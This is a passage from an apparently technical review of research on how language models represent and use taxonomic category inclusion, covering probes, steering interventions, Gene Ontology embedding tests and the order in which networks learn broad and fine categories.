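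The original concept vectors did badly on the same question. Texts about $S_3$ scored higher on the vector for abelian group than texts about the integers, probably because people who write about $S_3$ tend to discuss whether order matters. The vectors also failed to capture negation, so "the integers are not a field" scored about the same as "the integers are a field". They measure what a text discusses, which can include properties its subject lacks.

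### How the choice of texts changes the vector

Gangloff then built two other kinds of vector, both also differences between averages. The statement vector for a structure is the average last-token representation of "x is a c" for members minus the average for non-members. The question vector comes from questions such as "Is x a c? Answer yes or no." and uses the representation at the last token of the object's name, before the model has read the structure's name. The table gives the share of comparisons in which R1-Qwen-32B's vectors ranked a member above a non-member, as ranges across layers.

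| Tested on | Concept vector | Statement vector | Question vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts about the object | 0.54–0.59 | 0.55–0.76 | 0.73–0.89 |
| Statements | 0.45–0.67 | 0.80–0.91 | 0.66–0.73 |
| Questions | 0.44–0.52 | 0.60–0.70 | 0.82–0.89 |

The question vector also works on texts unlike the questions it came from, so a simple average of the right things can capture much of the membership relation. But in a stricter test on texts about the object, neither new vector got more than two of six pairs of member and near miss right. Much of the success in the table may therefore come from easier cases, where the non-member doesn't belong to the parent either.

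The question vector differs from the concept vector in its texts, its token position and the average that it subtracts. Gangloff changed all three at once, so we don't know how much each contributes to detecting membership. Separate comparisons show that token position and the subtracted average matter for simpler tasks. For recognizing which concept a text is about, averaging over all of a text's tokens gave 0.96 on R1-Qwen-7B, against 0.75 for the last token alone. When the subtracted average came from non-mathematical texts, texts about a structure scored almost as high on unrelated structures (a ratio of 0.91) as on their own parent (0.98). Subtracting the average over all the mathematical concepts changed these ratios to −0.03 and 0.76. If a concept vector fails a test of inclusion, researchers should therefore try other texts, token positions and subtracted averages before concluding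 that the model lacks the information.

### Reversing pairs of ordinary words

Two studies in 2026 tested direction with WordNet words and got very different scores. Diera and Scherp put both words of a pair into a short sentence, such as "The word dog relates to animal", and averaged the representations of all the sentence's tokens. They trained a linear probe to classify the relation from this average. They tested the probe on pairs in their original order and again with the words swapped, which turns a hypernym pair into a hyponym pair and vice versa. No word appeared in both training and test pairs. The table shows the accuracy at the best layer.

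| Model | Hypernym pairs, original | Hypernym pairs, reversed | Hyponym pairs, original | Hyponym pairs, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

Reversal had almost no effect on unrelated pairs, whose score stayed at 0.91 in Llama. For related pairs, the probe detected more than closeness, since closeness is the same in both orders. But a probe that had learned the relation itself should score just as well on reversed pairs, because a reversed hyponym pair is a hypernym pair. The drop of 0.24 in Llama shows that the probe relied partly on something else about the words or their positions.

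Diera and Scherp conclude that models encode hypernymy more robustly than hyponymy, but they label the pairs inconsistently. Their overview of the data lists dog followed by animal as a hypernym pair, while their description of the reversal test calls animal followed by dog a hypernym pair. The drop is real under either convention, but it's unclear whether the harder pairs start with the parent or with the child.

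Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, set a stricter test. They took the two words from different sentences, in texts where annotators had marked each word's WordNet sense. For each relation $r$, their probe computes a score from the first word's vector $e_w$ and the second word's vector $e_v$:

$$z_r = e_w^\top W_r\, e_v.$$

The learned matrix $W_r$ lets the probe's score depend on the order of the two concepts. Suppose dog is (1, 0), animal is (0, 1), and $W_r$ has a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. The score is then 1 for dog followed by animal and 0 for animal followed by dog, whereas the ordinary dot product is 0 in either order.

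Cao and colleagues counted a word pair as correct only if the probe chose the right relation in both orders, out of six relations and "unrelated". They then subtracted the score of a probe trained on random vectors. Llama 3.1 8B got 0.18 for hypernyms and 0.17 for hyponyms, the best results of any model. The fastText baseline, which gives each word the same vector in every context, got 0.06 and 0.11. Most of the information in Llama's vectors about which concept includes the other depends on the word itself. Hiding the word lowered both scores by an average of 0.17, while disrupting the context lowered them by 0.02 or less.

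They also tested whether the relation carries over from direct links to indirect ones. They trained the probe only on direct links, such as robin to bird and bird to animal, and then tested it on indirect pairs, such as robin and animal. Llama's score stayed more than 0.10 above the random control for pairs two to six links apart, but fell below it at nine. In a strict order of inclusion, a concept's ninth ancestor includes it just as fully as its first.

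The gap between the two studies comes partly from scoring, because Diera and Scherp scored the two orders separately. If one layer had produced both of Llama's results for hyponym pairs, between 54 and 65 percent of those pairs would have been right in both orders. That is still far above 0.18, so scoring alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Cao and colleagues also used the final layer for their main results, while Diera and Scherp picked the best layer and found the information concentrated in the middle of the network.

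Neither study fully excludes the generality shortcut. Both drew their unrelated pairs at random, which produces many pairs like dog and table but few like bat and bird. Relying on the shortcut is enough to pass a reversal test, because "animal" is the broader word in either position.

### Finding parents in the Gene Ontology

The same problem arises when people use text embeddings to organize a large vocabulary. The Gene Ontology is a taxonomy of biological terms with about 62,000 classes and 156,000 "is a kind of" links. In *OntoLearner*, a software library for building and testing such taxonomies, Babaei Giglou, D'Souza and colleagues (2026) measured how well embeddings find a term's parents. They ranked all the classes by cosine similarity to the term and checked whether its true parents were among the top 15. Seven general-purpose embedding models found only 20 to 23 percent of the parents.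 This rose to about 31 percent when a language model suggested possible parents before the search.

In a small part of the ontology, true parent-child pairs had similarities from 0.60 to 0.97, while some wrong pairs scored above 0.8, so no cutoff separates the true pairs from the wrong ones. The terms "cell migration", "regulation of cell migration" and "regulation of cell motility" had nearly the same vector, even though regulating cell migration is not a kind of cell migration and the ontology uses a different link between the two. Babaei Giglou and colleagues conclude that embeddings encode relatedness rather than inclusion.

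The conclusion fits the data, but the experiment couldn't have detected which term includes the other, because cosine similarity is symmetric. A term's nearest neighbors also include its siblings, its children and terms for related processes, which leaves fewer of the 15 places for its parents. A probe that treats the two terms differently might find more in the same vectors.

Asking a language model to check the candidates doesn't fully solve the problem. On 393 test pairs from the Gene Ontology, covering "is a kind of" and other relations, Qwen3 8B wrongly accepted 159 pairs and wrongly rejected only 4. We would expect this if the model often mistook relatedness for the relation being tested. But on 223 pairs from a materials science ontology, the same model wrongly accepted 6 and wrongly rejected 34, so the bias depends on the ontology. Curators should measure both kinds of error on their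 own ontology before using such a system.

### Separate vectors and shared sentences

The results for direction range from chance to nearly perfect, and they were better in the studies where the model had read both concepts together. Probes did well on the statements about mathematical objects and on Diera and Scherp's sentences, which gave the model both concepts. Results were poor in Cao and colleagues' test and in Gangloff's inclusion graph, where each vector came from text about one concept. A model that reads "dog" and "animal" in the same sentence may work out how they are related while reading, even if neither word's own vector contains the answer.

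This can't be the whole explanation, because the question vectors detect membership at the object's name, before the model has read the name of the structure. An object's representation must therefore already contain something about the classes it belongs to. The type of concept may also matter, since mathematical definitions are exact, while many WordNet links are debatable or join rare words.

A model that reads both concepts together may also answer inconsistently. In *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs*, Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka (2026) asked 17 language models, including two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, how two concepts were related, given a dictionary definition of each. The definitions never contained the words themselves, so the models couldn't rely on which words occur together. Each model answered once for each order of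 the definitions, and a pair counted as correct only if both answers were right. Across all relations, only eight models did significantly better than random guessing, and the models often contradicted themselves about which concept was more general. They had to answer with a single digit and without step-by-step reasoning, so the result concerns their immediate judgments.

No study has varied these factors one at a time. A direct comparison would use one model and one set of pairs, present the two concepts in the same sentence and then in separate sentences, and apply the same scoring rule at every layer. It would also need near misses made of ordinary words, such as bat and bird, to show whether a probe that passes the reversal test detects inclusion or only which word is broader.

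## Testing whether a model uses the hierarchy it encodes

A probe that detects category inclusion perfectly would not show that the model uses that information. Suppose a model's answers about dogs depend only on the first entry of a vector, and the second entry is 1 for mammals and 0 for everything else. A probe could identify mammals perfectly from the second entry, but changing that entry would not affect the model's answers about dogs.

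*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested whether BERT, an early language model from Google, uses the information that a probe can recover from it. The experiment removed information such as a word's part of speech and measured the effect on the model's word predictions. A high probe score did not guarantee that the predictions depended on the information. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the last layer recovered the correct answer in 74 percent of the trials that the model answered incorrectly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the opposite in image models that count objects. Swapping in some middle-layer vectors from another image changed the model's answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from those vectors.

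### Mapping a child to its parent and back

Sakata and colleagues use Linear Hierarchical Encoding (LHE) to test whether models use a hierarchy. LHE produces one direction per parent concept, which is used both to read a child's parent from its representation and to push the model toward a different parent. Unlike Park and colleagues' test on unembedding vectors, LHE applies to a model's middle layers and to names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth".

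The prompt contains five solved multiple-choice questions and then asks for the parent of a new item, say Tokyo. Let $s$ be the model's state at the last token of "Tokyo" in an early layer, and $o$ the average state over the tokens of "Japan" in a later one. In Llama 3.1 8B, these are layers 12 and 21. If the rest of the prompt stays fixed, $o$ is a function of $s$. The function is complicated, but it is nearly linear for small changes. Its Jacobian matrix lists how much each entry of $o$ changes per unit of change in each entry of $s$. Sakata and colleagues average the Jacobians from eight examples to get a matrix $W$, and average the remainders to get a constant $b$:

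$$R(s) = Ws + b.$$

They fit a separate map for each domain and each step between levels, such as city to country. Because $W$ comes from the model's computation, there is more reason to expect its directions to affect the output than those of a probe, which learns its rule from labels.

The next step runs the map backward, from "Japan" to the kind of child state that leads there. An exact inverse would be unstable. If $W$ stretches one direction by 2 and another by 0.01, its inverse multiplies the second by 100, and an error of 0.1 becomes an error of 10. LHE therefore uses a low-rank inverse $W^\dagger$, which keeps only the $k$ directions that $W$ stretches most and ignores the rest. The direction for parent $c$ is an average over the $n_c$ examples that have this parent, rescaled to length one:

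$$\tilde v_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{n:\,\text{parent}(n)=c} W^\dagger (o_n - b), \qquad v_c = \frac{\tilde v_c}{\lVert \tilde v_c\rVert}.$$

To decode a child's parent, Sakata and colleagues pick the direction with the largest dot product with the child's state. To swap one parent for another, they change the state $h$ at the last token of the child's name in every layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \beta \lVert h\rVert \left(v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}}\right).$$

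The constant $\beta$ is 0.085 for Llama 3.1 8B, so each push is about 12 percent as long as the state if the two directions are perpendicular. The swap counts as a success if the model then gives the new parent a higher probability than the old one. For a parent with several tokens, the score is the probability of its least likely token.

### Scores and controls

The experiments covered two Llama and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and five domains: locations, persons, organizations, organisms and research topics. Only the organisms clearly form a strict taxonomy. A panther is a kind of carnivore, but Tokyo is a part of Japan, and Babe Ruth is an instance of a baseball player. The results cover only items whose parent the model could already pick in a multiple-choice question, because Sakata and colleagues excluded the rest.

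They fitted the maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others. For locations, they fitted on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested on Asia and Africa. The direction for Japan still has to come from examples of Japanese places, so the test shows that the map works on new branches, but not that the method can find a parent without examples.

The table gives the average scores over the five domains.

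| Model | Decoding | Decoding, shuffled parents | Intervention | Intervention, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.84 | 0.018 | 0.57 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.007 | 0.56 | 0.001 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.007 | 0.47 | 0.001 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.016 | 0.35 | 0.014 |

The shuffled control is weaker than it looks because a low score was certain. Sakata and colleagues kept the fitted directions and gave each test item a wrong parent from the same level. A method that gets 75 percent of the true parents right can match at most 25 percent of the wrong ones. Fitting the directions to shuffled parents would have been a harder test. The random directions, which had the same length as the real ones, do rule out the possibility that any push of that size flips the answer.

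The two baselines are more informative. Input averaging uses the average state of a parent's children as its direction, so it captures little more than closeness. The other baseline, a linear support vector machine (SVM), is a classifier trained on labeled child states, and it had the advantage of access to some of the test data. On Llama 3.1 8B, input averaging scored 0.40 for decoding and 0.16 for intervention, and the SVM scored 0.55 and 0.35. LHE decoded better than both in all 20 combinations of model and domain, and its interventions worked best in all but two, locations and organisms in Qwen3 14B.

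The intervention score is also lenient, because the new parent only has to rank above the old one. In a separate test in which only the direct parent was supposed to change, the new parent ranked first among all the answer choices in 31 to 38 percent of cases, up from about 1 percent without the edit. The pushes also had side effects. When Sakata and colleagues applied a push meant for one parent's children to an item with a third parent, Llama 3.1 8B answered incorrectly on 21 percent of the questions it had previously got right.

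In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied linear maps of this type to the subjects of other relations and found that the maps extract broad properties. For instance, a map for the country of a capital city overlaps with one for the country of a dish. LHE's map may likewise pick up that Tokyo is Japanese in some general way, rather than that it is part of Japan.

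### Why good decoding can come with weak interventions

The gap between decoding and use was widest in Qwen3 14B. On the organisms that all four models knew, LHE decoded the parent 80 percent of the time in this model, but its interventions succeeded 12 percent of the time. In Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 90 and 65 percent. Interventions on research topics scored low in every model, from 0.12 to 0.19 on the shared items.

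The scores depend heavily on the prompt, so low scores are not enough to conclude that Qwen3 14B ignores the parent relation. When a plain list of sentences such as "a panther is a carnivore" replaced the multiple-choice questions, scores on organisms rose. Even input averaging rose from 0.15 to 0.54 in Qwen3 14B, while LHE rose from 0.41 to 0.63 in Qwen3 8B and from 0.57 to 0.80 in Llama 3.1 8B. The low scores may therefore partly reflect how the models handle multiple-choice questions.

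The choice of layers matters even more. These are the intervention scores for Llama 3.1 8B when Sakata and colleagues restricted the push to some of its 32 layers:

| Layers changed | Intervention score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.56 |
| 1–10 | 0.40 |
| 12–21 | 0.04 |
| 21–30 | 0.002 |

The method reads the child's state at layer 12, but pushing on that state at layer 12 or later has almost no effect. By then, attention has probably copied the relevant information from "Tokyo" to the position where the model writes its answer, so what remains at "Tokyo" is still readable but no longer affects the answer. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports a similar pattern for how many digits a number has. Pushing Llama 3 8B along the category direction changed its confidence by 0.62 at layer 5 but by only 0.02 at layer 16, where a probe could read the category perfectly.

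Further training can also widen the gap between decoding and intervention. In Meta's instruction-tuned versions of the two Llama models, decoding scores fell by 0.04 to 0.05 and intervention scores by 0.07 to 0.10. An effect found in one context may not hold in another. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a push that moved a model's answers one way in an empty prompt moved them the opposite way after a long conversation.

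### Separate subspaces with a similar arrangement

LHE requires choosing how many directions to keep in the inverse. On Llama 3.1 8B, both scores peaked with about 150 to 250 directions, or 4 to 6 percent of the 4,096 available. The useful information therefore occupies a small part of the space, but far more than a single "parent" direction.

Different domains appear to use different parts of the child's state. Sakata and colleagues compared the directions in that state to which two maps respond most strongly, using the same overlap measure as Nava and Wyart. Identical subspaces score 1, and random subspaces of 160 directions out of 4,096 would average 0.04. The overlap was consistently lower when the maps came from different domains. When they fitted a map on one domain and used it on another, decoding often stayed fairly accurate, but interventions worked much less often and almost never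 succeeded for some pairs of domains.

Replacing the separate maps with shared ones gives a less clear result. Domain-specific maps made a large practical difference in only one of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B, where the intervention score was 0.51 with one map per domain and 0.36 with a single map for all five. In the other three models, the single map lowered the score by only 0.02 to 0.04. The domains could still have separate subspaces, because a map fitted to examples from every domain can contain several subspaces side by side.

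Sakata and colleagues argue that concepts are arranged similarly within each subspace, even though the subspaces differ. In two-dimensional plots, concepts on the same branch cluster together, and within a branch they separate by level. These plots discard most of the dimensions, and the points in two domains have no obvious pairing, since no animal corresponds to Tokyo. Persistent homology, a technique from topology, avoids both problems.

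Persistent homology places a ball around every point and grows all the balls at the same rate. When two balls touch, their points join into one group. For six points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, two groups of three form at radius 0.5 and join at radius 4. The method records when groups merge and, in higher dimensions, when loops appear and disappear. The Wasserstein distance between two such records measures roughly how far the entries of one must move to match the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, this distance averaged 1.88 between the hierarchical domains and 4.87 between those domains and the controls, which were random vectors and nouns from four collections of text.

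The result adds a numerical comparison to the plots, but it does not show that the shared shape is a taxonomy. The six points on the line look the same whether the groups are mammals and birds or two random mixtures of animals. The controls also differ in more than hierarchy, because the domain vectors had been passed through the inverse map and averaged over children, while the nouns came straight from a model layer. A fairer control would assign children to random parents and process them in the same way.

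### Moving Tokyo to France

A stronger test of whether the model uses the hierarchy is to edit one link and check how its answers about the levels above change. Suppose we push the representation of Tokyo from Japan to France and change nothing else. If the model works out the region and continent from the country, it should now place Tokyo in Western Europe and Europe. If we push it from Japan to China, the model should still place Tokyo in Eastern Asia and Asia.

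Sakata and colleagues ran this experiment with separate questions for the country, region and continent. Each prompt included solved examples that showed which level to answer with. If an ancestor was supposed to change, the new label had to score higher than the old one. If it was supposed to stay the same, the correct label still had to rank first. The table gives LHE's success rates on Llama 3.1 8B for 361 places.

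| New country | Country (one hop) | Region (two hops) | Continent (three hops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same region | changed: 0.42 | kept: 0.85 | kept: 0.85 |
| In another region of the same continent | changed: 0.32 | changed: 0.55 | kept: 0.85 |
| On another continent | changed: 0.30 | changed: 0.56 | changed: 0.63 |

The push toward France failed for Tokyo, as Japan remained the top answer. A push toward Morocco worked for Tiberias, a city in Israel, and the model then favored Morocco over Israel, Northern Africa over Western Asia, and Africa over Asia.

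LHE often changed ancestors when it should have, and did so more often than either baseline. Its high rates for keeping an ancestor are less impressive, because an edit that does nothing also keeps it. Input averaging kept ancestors slightly more often than LHE, at rates of 0.86 to 0.87, but its success rates on changes were only 0.12 to 0.35. Across all five domains, 65 percent of LHE's attempted changes failed in Llama 3.1 8B, and in 86 percent of those failures the model's top answer stayed the same.

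In the bottom row of the table, the continent changed in 63 percent of cases and the country in 30 percent. So for at least a third of the places, the model favored the new continent over the old one but not the new country. This is hard to reconcile with a symbolic tree, in which the model would derive the continent from the country and the continent could change only when the country did. All three answers changed together in at most 30 percent of cases, but the exact share can't be determined from the averages.

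The changes higher up have a simpler explanation. The direction for France is an average over French places, so it also contains whatever European places have in common. Subtracting the direction for Japan removes what Asian places have in common. The edit therefore pushes Tokyo toward Europe directly, and graded similarity would be enough to produce the effect. Models can also reach two-step answers either directly or through a detectable intermediate step, as *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found on tasks such as translating the antonym of a word.

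The results for organisms vary by model, from nearly treelike to the opposite. When the new parent belonged to a different class of organism, 84 percent of the 55 organisms in Llama 3.1 8B changed parent and 98 percent changed class, so at least 82 percent changed both. In Qwen3 14B, 80 percent of 50 organisms changed class but only 2 percent changed parent, as if a panther had become a bird but remained a carnivore. Llama's results are consistent with using a taxonomy, but they could also arise if all the organisms were simply pushed toward birds.

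These questions test only whether the model can name a category's ancestors. An edit that makes the model classify a panther as a bird should also make it attribute feathers to the panther, but Powell and colleagues found that changing the category label often doesn't change the properties the model attributes.

### Whether a parent's properties reach its children

Rodriguez and colleagues learned a rotation of the representation that gathers the answer to "is B a kind of A?" into a few coordinates, and used it for their swaps between prompts about "daxable" things. The swap worked best at the last token of the more specific noun, around layer 10 in Mistral 7B and between layers 10 and 20 in Gemma 2 9B. The models use information at that point to determine whether a property carries over.

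The information reflects similarity as well as taxonomy. A model's probability of saying yes had a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.68 with human similarity judgments, and of 0.26 to 0.42 with similarity derived from text. Rodriguez and colleagues also fitted the rotation only on similar members and dissimilar nonmembers, so that it could rely on either category membership or similarity. It then did substantially worse on dissimilar members and similar nonmembers in all four models. The properties were made up, but the models may have memorized the categories, so Sobotka and colleagues invented the entities as well.

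Models can also encode a taxonomic fact without applying it. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* compared seven language models with versions that had further training on images. In most pairs, the two versions did about equally well on direct questions, such as whether a cat is an animal. The models were also given a written description of a scene that included, for example, a dog, and asked whether there were any mammals. Six of the seven image-trained versions did better on these questions, which contained only text. The strictest score, hierarchical consistency, requires correct answers about the dog and every category above it in the taxonomy. A model that independently gets each of five levels right 90 percent of the time would get all five right only 59 percent of the time.

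Some models do not know the taxonomic facts themselves. In *The LLM Bottleneck*, Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) tested models on about a million multiple-choice questions about images. They found that models could recognize an anemone fish but fail to identify it as a vertebrate. They traced the problem to the language models inside these systems, many of which did not know even well-established biological taxonomies. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) found another source of error. When asked whether a picture showed a given category, models did worst when the category was wrong but similar to the right one.

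A model or probe can get individual links right and still be inconsistent. Cao and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng tested BERT with a probe. When the probe correctly classified both links in a chain such as dog, mammal, animal, it also correctly linked the first term to the last in only about 80 percent of cases. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to produce examples and properties of a concept and later to judge their own output. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the average was 0.89 for single examples, 0.77 for whether something has a property and 0.60 for lists of examples. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and in a medical test the more consistent models also tended to repeat more of the errors that physicians had identified.

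Real categories have exceptions, so a model that always passes properties down from a category to its members will also make mistakes. For example, ostriches are birds that can't fly. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) wrote prompts that stated such rules and exceptions in invented words, then changed them one at a time. On single chains of categories, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 86 percent on easy problems to 54 percent on hard ones. On branching hierarchies, where an exception for one branch must not affect its siblings, accuracy fell from 73 to 36 percent.

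## Teaching a model an invented taxonomy

When a model extends a property from dogs to corgis, it may be using the category, or it may be relying on thousands of training sentences in which dogs and corgis do the same things. Nobody can list every training sentence about dogs, but experimenters can write every sentence that mentions an invented concept such as a "ruper". They then know which of its properties appeared in training and which the model has to infer. They can also remove the taxonomy from the data, leave the rest unchanged and see whether the model's inferences change, which would be practically impossible with dogs.

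Such experiments are older than large language models. In a 2004 book, the psychologists Timothy Rogers and James McClelland described training small networks to give the properties of a few plants and animals. The networks separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally one species from another. "Canary" was in effect an invented concept, because the networks' only information about canaries came from the experimenters' list of properties.

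### Why broad distinctions come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explained this order mathematically. They studied a deep linear network, which only multiplies its input by two matrices, one after the other:

$$\hat y = W_2 W_1 x.$$

The input $x$ identifies an item, such as a canary, and the output $\hat y$ contains a predicted value for each property. Training starts from small random weights and adjusts both matrices in small steps to reduce the squared error. A single matrix could compute everything the two can, but it would learn differently.

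The theory starts from a matrix $\Sigma^{yx}$ that records how strongly each property goes with each item. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into a sum:

$$\Sigma^{yx} = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u^\alpha v^{\alpha\top}.$$

Each term links a pattern over items, $v^\alpha$, to a pattern over properties, $u^\alpha$. The singular value $s_\alpha$ measures how much of the data the link accounts for. If the items are equally common and their input vectors are unrelated, the network learns each term independently of the others. A term that starts at strength $a_0$ grows along an S-shaped curve,

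$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0},$$

where $\tau$ depends on the learning rate. If the starting strength is a small number $\varepsilon$, the time until the term is within $\varepsilon$ of its final value is approximately

$$t = \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}.$$

Terms with large singular values therefore finish first.

Saxe and colleagues illustrate this with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flies, swims, has bark, has petals). Every item then has three properties. It shares two of them with its sibling and one with each item on the other branch:

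$$\begin{pmatrix} 3&2&1&1\\ 2&3&1&1\\ 1&1&3&2\\ 1&1&2&3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix are the squares of the singular values. For animals against plants, the pattern is (1, 1, −1, −1), the eigenvalue is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, and the singular value is 1.73. The table gives all four terms, with learning times in units of $\tau$ for $\varepsilon = 0.001$. (It uses the list of properties itself as $\Sigma^{yx}$, since a constant factor would only change the unit of time.)

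| What the network learns | Singular value | Time with two matrices | Time with one matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 2.98 | 7.88 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 4.31 | 7.46 |
| Canary against salmon | 1.00 | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| Oak against rose | 1.00 | 6.91 | 6.91 |

With one matrix, the learning time is $\tau \ln(s/\varepsilon)$, which hardly depends on the singular value $s$, and all the terms reach half their strength at the same moment. The broad-to-fine order requires both hierarchical data and a second matrix.

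Between the second and third stages, the network makes a characteristic mistake. It has learned that salmon are like canaries but not yet how they differ, so its output for "salmon can fly" rises to about 0.38 before falling back to zero. Children also temporarily hold false beliefs of this kind, such as that worms have bones.

The same stage affects how far the network extends a new fact. Suppose we teach it that canaries have some new property by changing only the weights that lead to that property. The prediction for another item $j$ is then

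$$\hat y_j = \frac{h_j^\top h_{\text{canary}}}{\lVert h_{\text{canary}}\rVert^2},$$

where $h$ is an item's vector after the first matrix. In the example, once the network can distinguish animals from plants but not canaries from salmon, it predicts the property at 1.00 for salmon and 0.21 for oaks. By the end of training, the figures are 0.37 and 0.14. A network that knows the individual species well is thus more cautious about extending facts from one to another.

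According to the theory, a network learns the strongest distinctions first, and these aren't always the broadest. If the classes at a middle level have sharply opposed properties, the singular values there can exceed those for the top split, in which case the network learns the middle level first.

### The order of learning in larger networks

Modern networks are not linear, so the order has to be checked by experiment. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, extended the result to next-token prediction, but only for squared error and for a model that can freely adjust each context's vector. They also trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on sentences about organisms and their attributes. The transformer could distinguish animals from plants within 20 passes through the training data, and it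 learned finer classes, such as things that live in water, between passes 40 and 200.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, trained a transformer on an invented grammar with three nested levels of word categories. The model's word vectors formed the broadest categories by step 24,000, the middle ones by step 69,000 and the narrowest by step 134,000. The categories depend only on which words may follow which, so the experiment tests the order in which a model learns them when the words have no meanings.

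The best evidence from realistic training comes from image classifiers. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, trained networks to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, then grouped the predictions into three superclasses from WordNet: 522 classes of artifacts, 398 of animals and 80 others. ResNet-50, a standard image network, reached 95 percent of its best accuracy on these superclasses after 6 epochs, but took 64 epochs to do the same for three random groups of the same sizes, which are equally easy to guess. The early errors therefore mostly confused one animal with another or one artifact with another. The network could make such errors because animals look alike, without having a separate representation of "animal".

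Malashin and colleagues also compared distances between classes inside the network with their distances in WordNet. The correlation rose quickly in the first five epochs, peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training and then declined. They connect the decline to neural collapse, a state that classifiers approach when they are trained until they make no errors on the training images. In this state, all classes are equally far apart in the last layer, so a tabby cat is no closer to a tiger than to a truck. A hierarchy in the last layer can therefore be temporary, and a test on a fully trained classifier may miss it.

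*Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (Filus and Żarski, 2025) found a similar pattern in six image networks. The vectors for the most similar classes moved closer together until about epoch 15 in convolutional networks and epoch 40 in vision transformers, then moved apart. Agreement with WordNet rose fastest in the early phase.

In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) found single-class features before superclass features. This seems to contradict this order, but the experiment couldn't show whether broad distinctions came first. They trained sparse autoencoders on a small vision transformer and classified the features they found. After one epoch, 70 features responded to a single class and none to a superclass. After 300 epochs, the numbers were 461 and 42. A superclass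 feature had to cover between two and ten classes with the same immediate parent in WordNet, so a feature for all 398 animal classes would not have counted.

The evidence from language models trained on ordinary text is mixed. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tracked which words GPT-2 small predicted after verbs of giving and verbs of motion during training. Its predictions began to differ between the two classes 50 training steps before they differed between verbs within a class. For another pair of classes, the differences between and within classes appeared at the same time. When Jian and Manning replaced the model with word counts from a growing sample of text, the individual verbs diverged first, so simple counting would not produce the model's order.

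If models learn whole categories of words in broad-to-fine order, they must do so over a short part of training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that probes on Pythia 160M first detected 35 such categories between steps 128 and 1,000 of a 143,000-step training run, 19 of them at the same checkpoint.

Two studies with methods related to sparse autoencoders found that specific features appeared before more abstract ones. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that early features in a one-billion-parameter model mostly detect word parts such as suffixes, while more abstract grammatical features come later. In *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025), features for single tokens became common before features for groups of related words. Neither study compares levels of a taxonomy, and a suffix may be a stronger pattern than a concept. The results are therefore compatible with a theory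 that models learn the strongest patterns first, but they count against a general rule that models learn abstract things before specific ones.

### Eight made-up entities

Sobotka and colleagues added an invented taxonomy to the training data of real language models. They used Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. The researchers could therefore load a partly trained model and continue training it on its original data plus a small amount of new text.

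The taxonomy is a binary tree with eight entities at the bottom. Each of the seven nodes above them has two properties, and every entity inherits the properties of the three nodes on its path to the top. Siblings therefore share all six inherited properties. Entities whose closest common ancestor is one level higher share four, and the rest share two. All names and properties are made-up words, as in "bisder chubbles bragely". The text contains no category names or statements that one thing is a kind of another, so a model can infer the tree only from which entities share properties.

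To test for inference, Sobotka and colleagues stated one extra property, the probe property $P$, for a single entity and withheld it from the sibling, which is the target $E$. (This "probe" is a fact, not a classifier.) Each of the six other entities got a control property $C_i$ of its own. The measure is how much more likely the model finds $P$ than the control properties when it completes a sentence about the target:

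$$\text{induction advantage} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\left(\log p(P \mid f(E)) - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{C_i \in C}\log p(C_i \mid f(E))\right).$$

Here $F$ is a set of 12 sentence templates, $f(E)$ is a template with the target's name filled in, and $C$ is the set of control properties. Ten of the templates never appeared in training. If $P$ is four times as likely as each control property, the advantage is $\ln 4 = 1.39$. If the taxonomy makes no difference, the advantage should be about zero. Every property consists of a verb and an adverb. The templates supplied the verb, and the comparison used only the adverbs, which were matched for length in tokens.

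The invented facts made up 2 to 4 percent of the tokens for 5,000 training steps. Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B both gave the highest probability to facts they had seen. The probe property for the sibling came next, well above the control properties. The pattern held on average over three runs, each with a new vocabulary.

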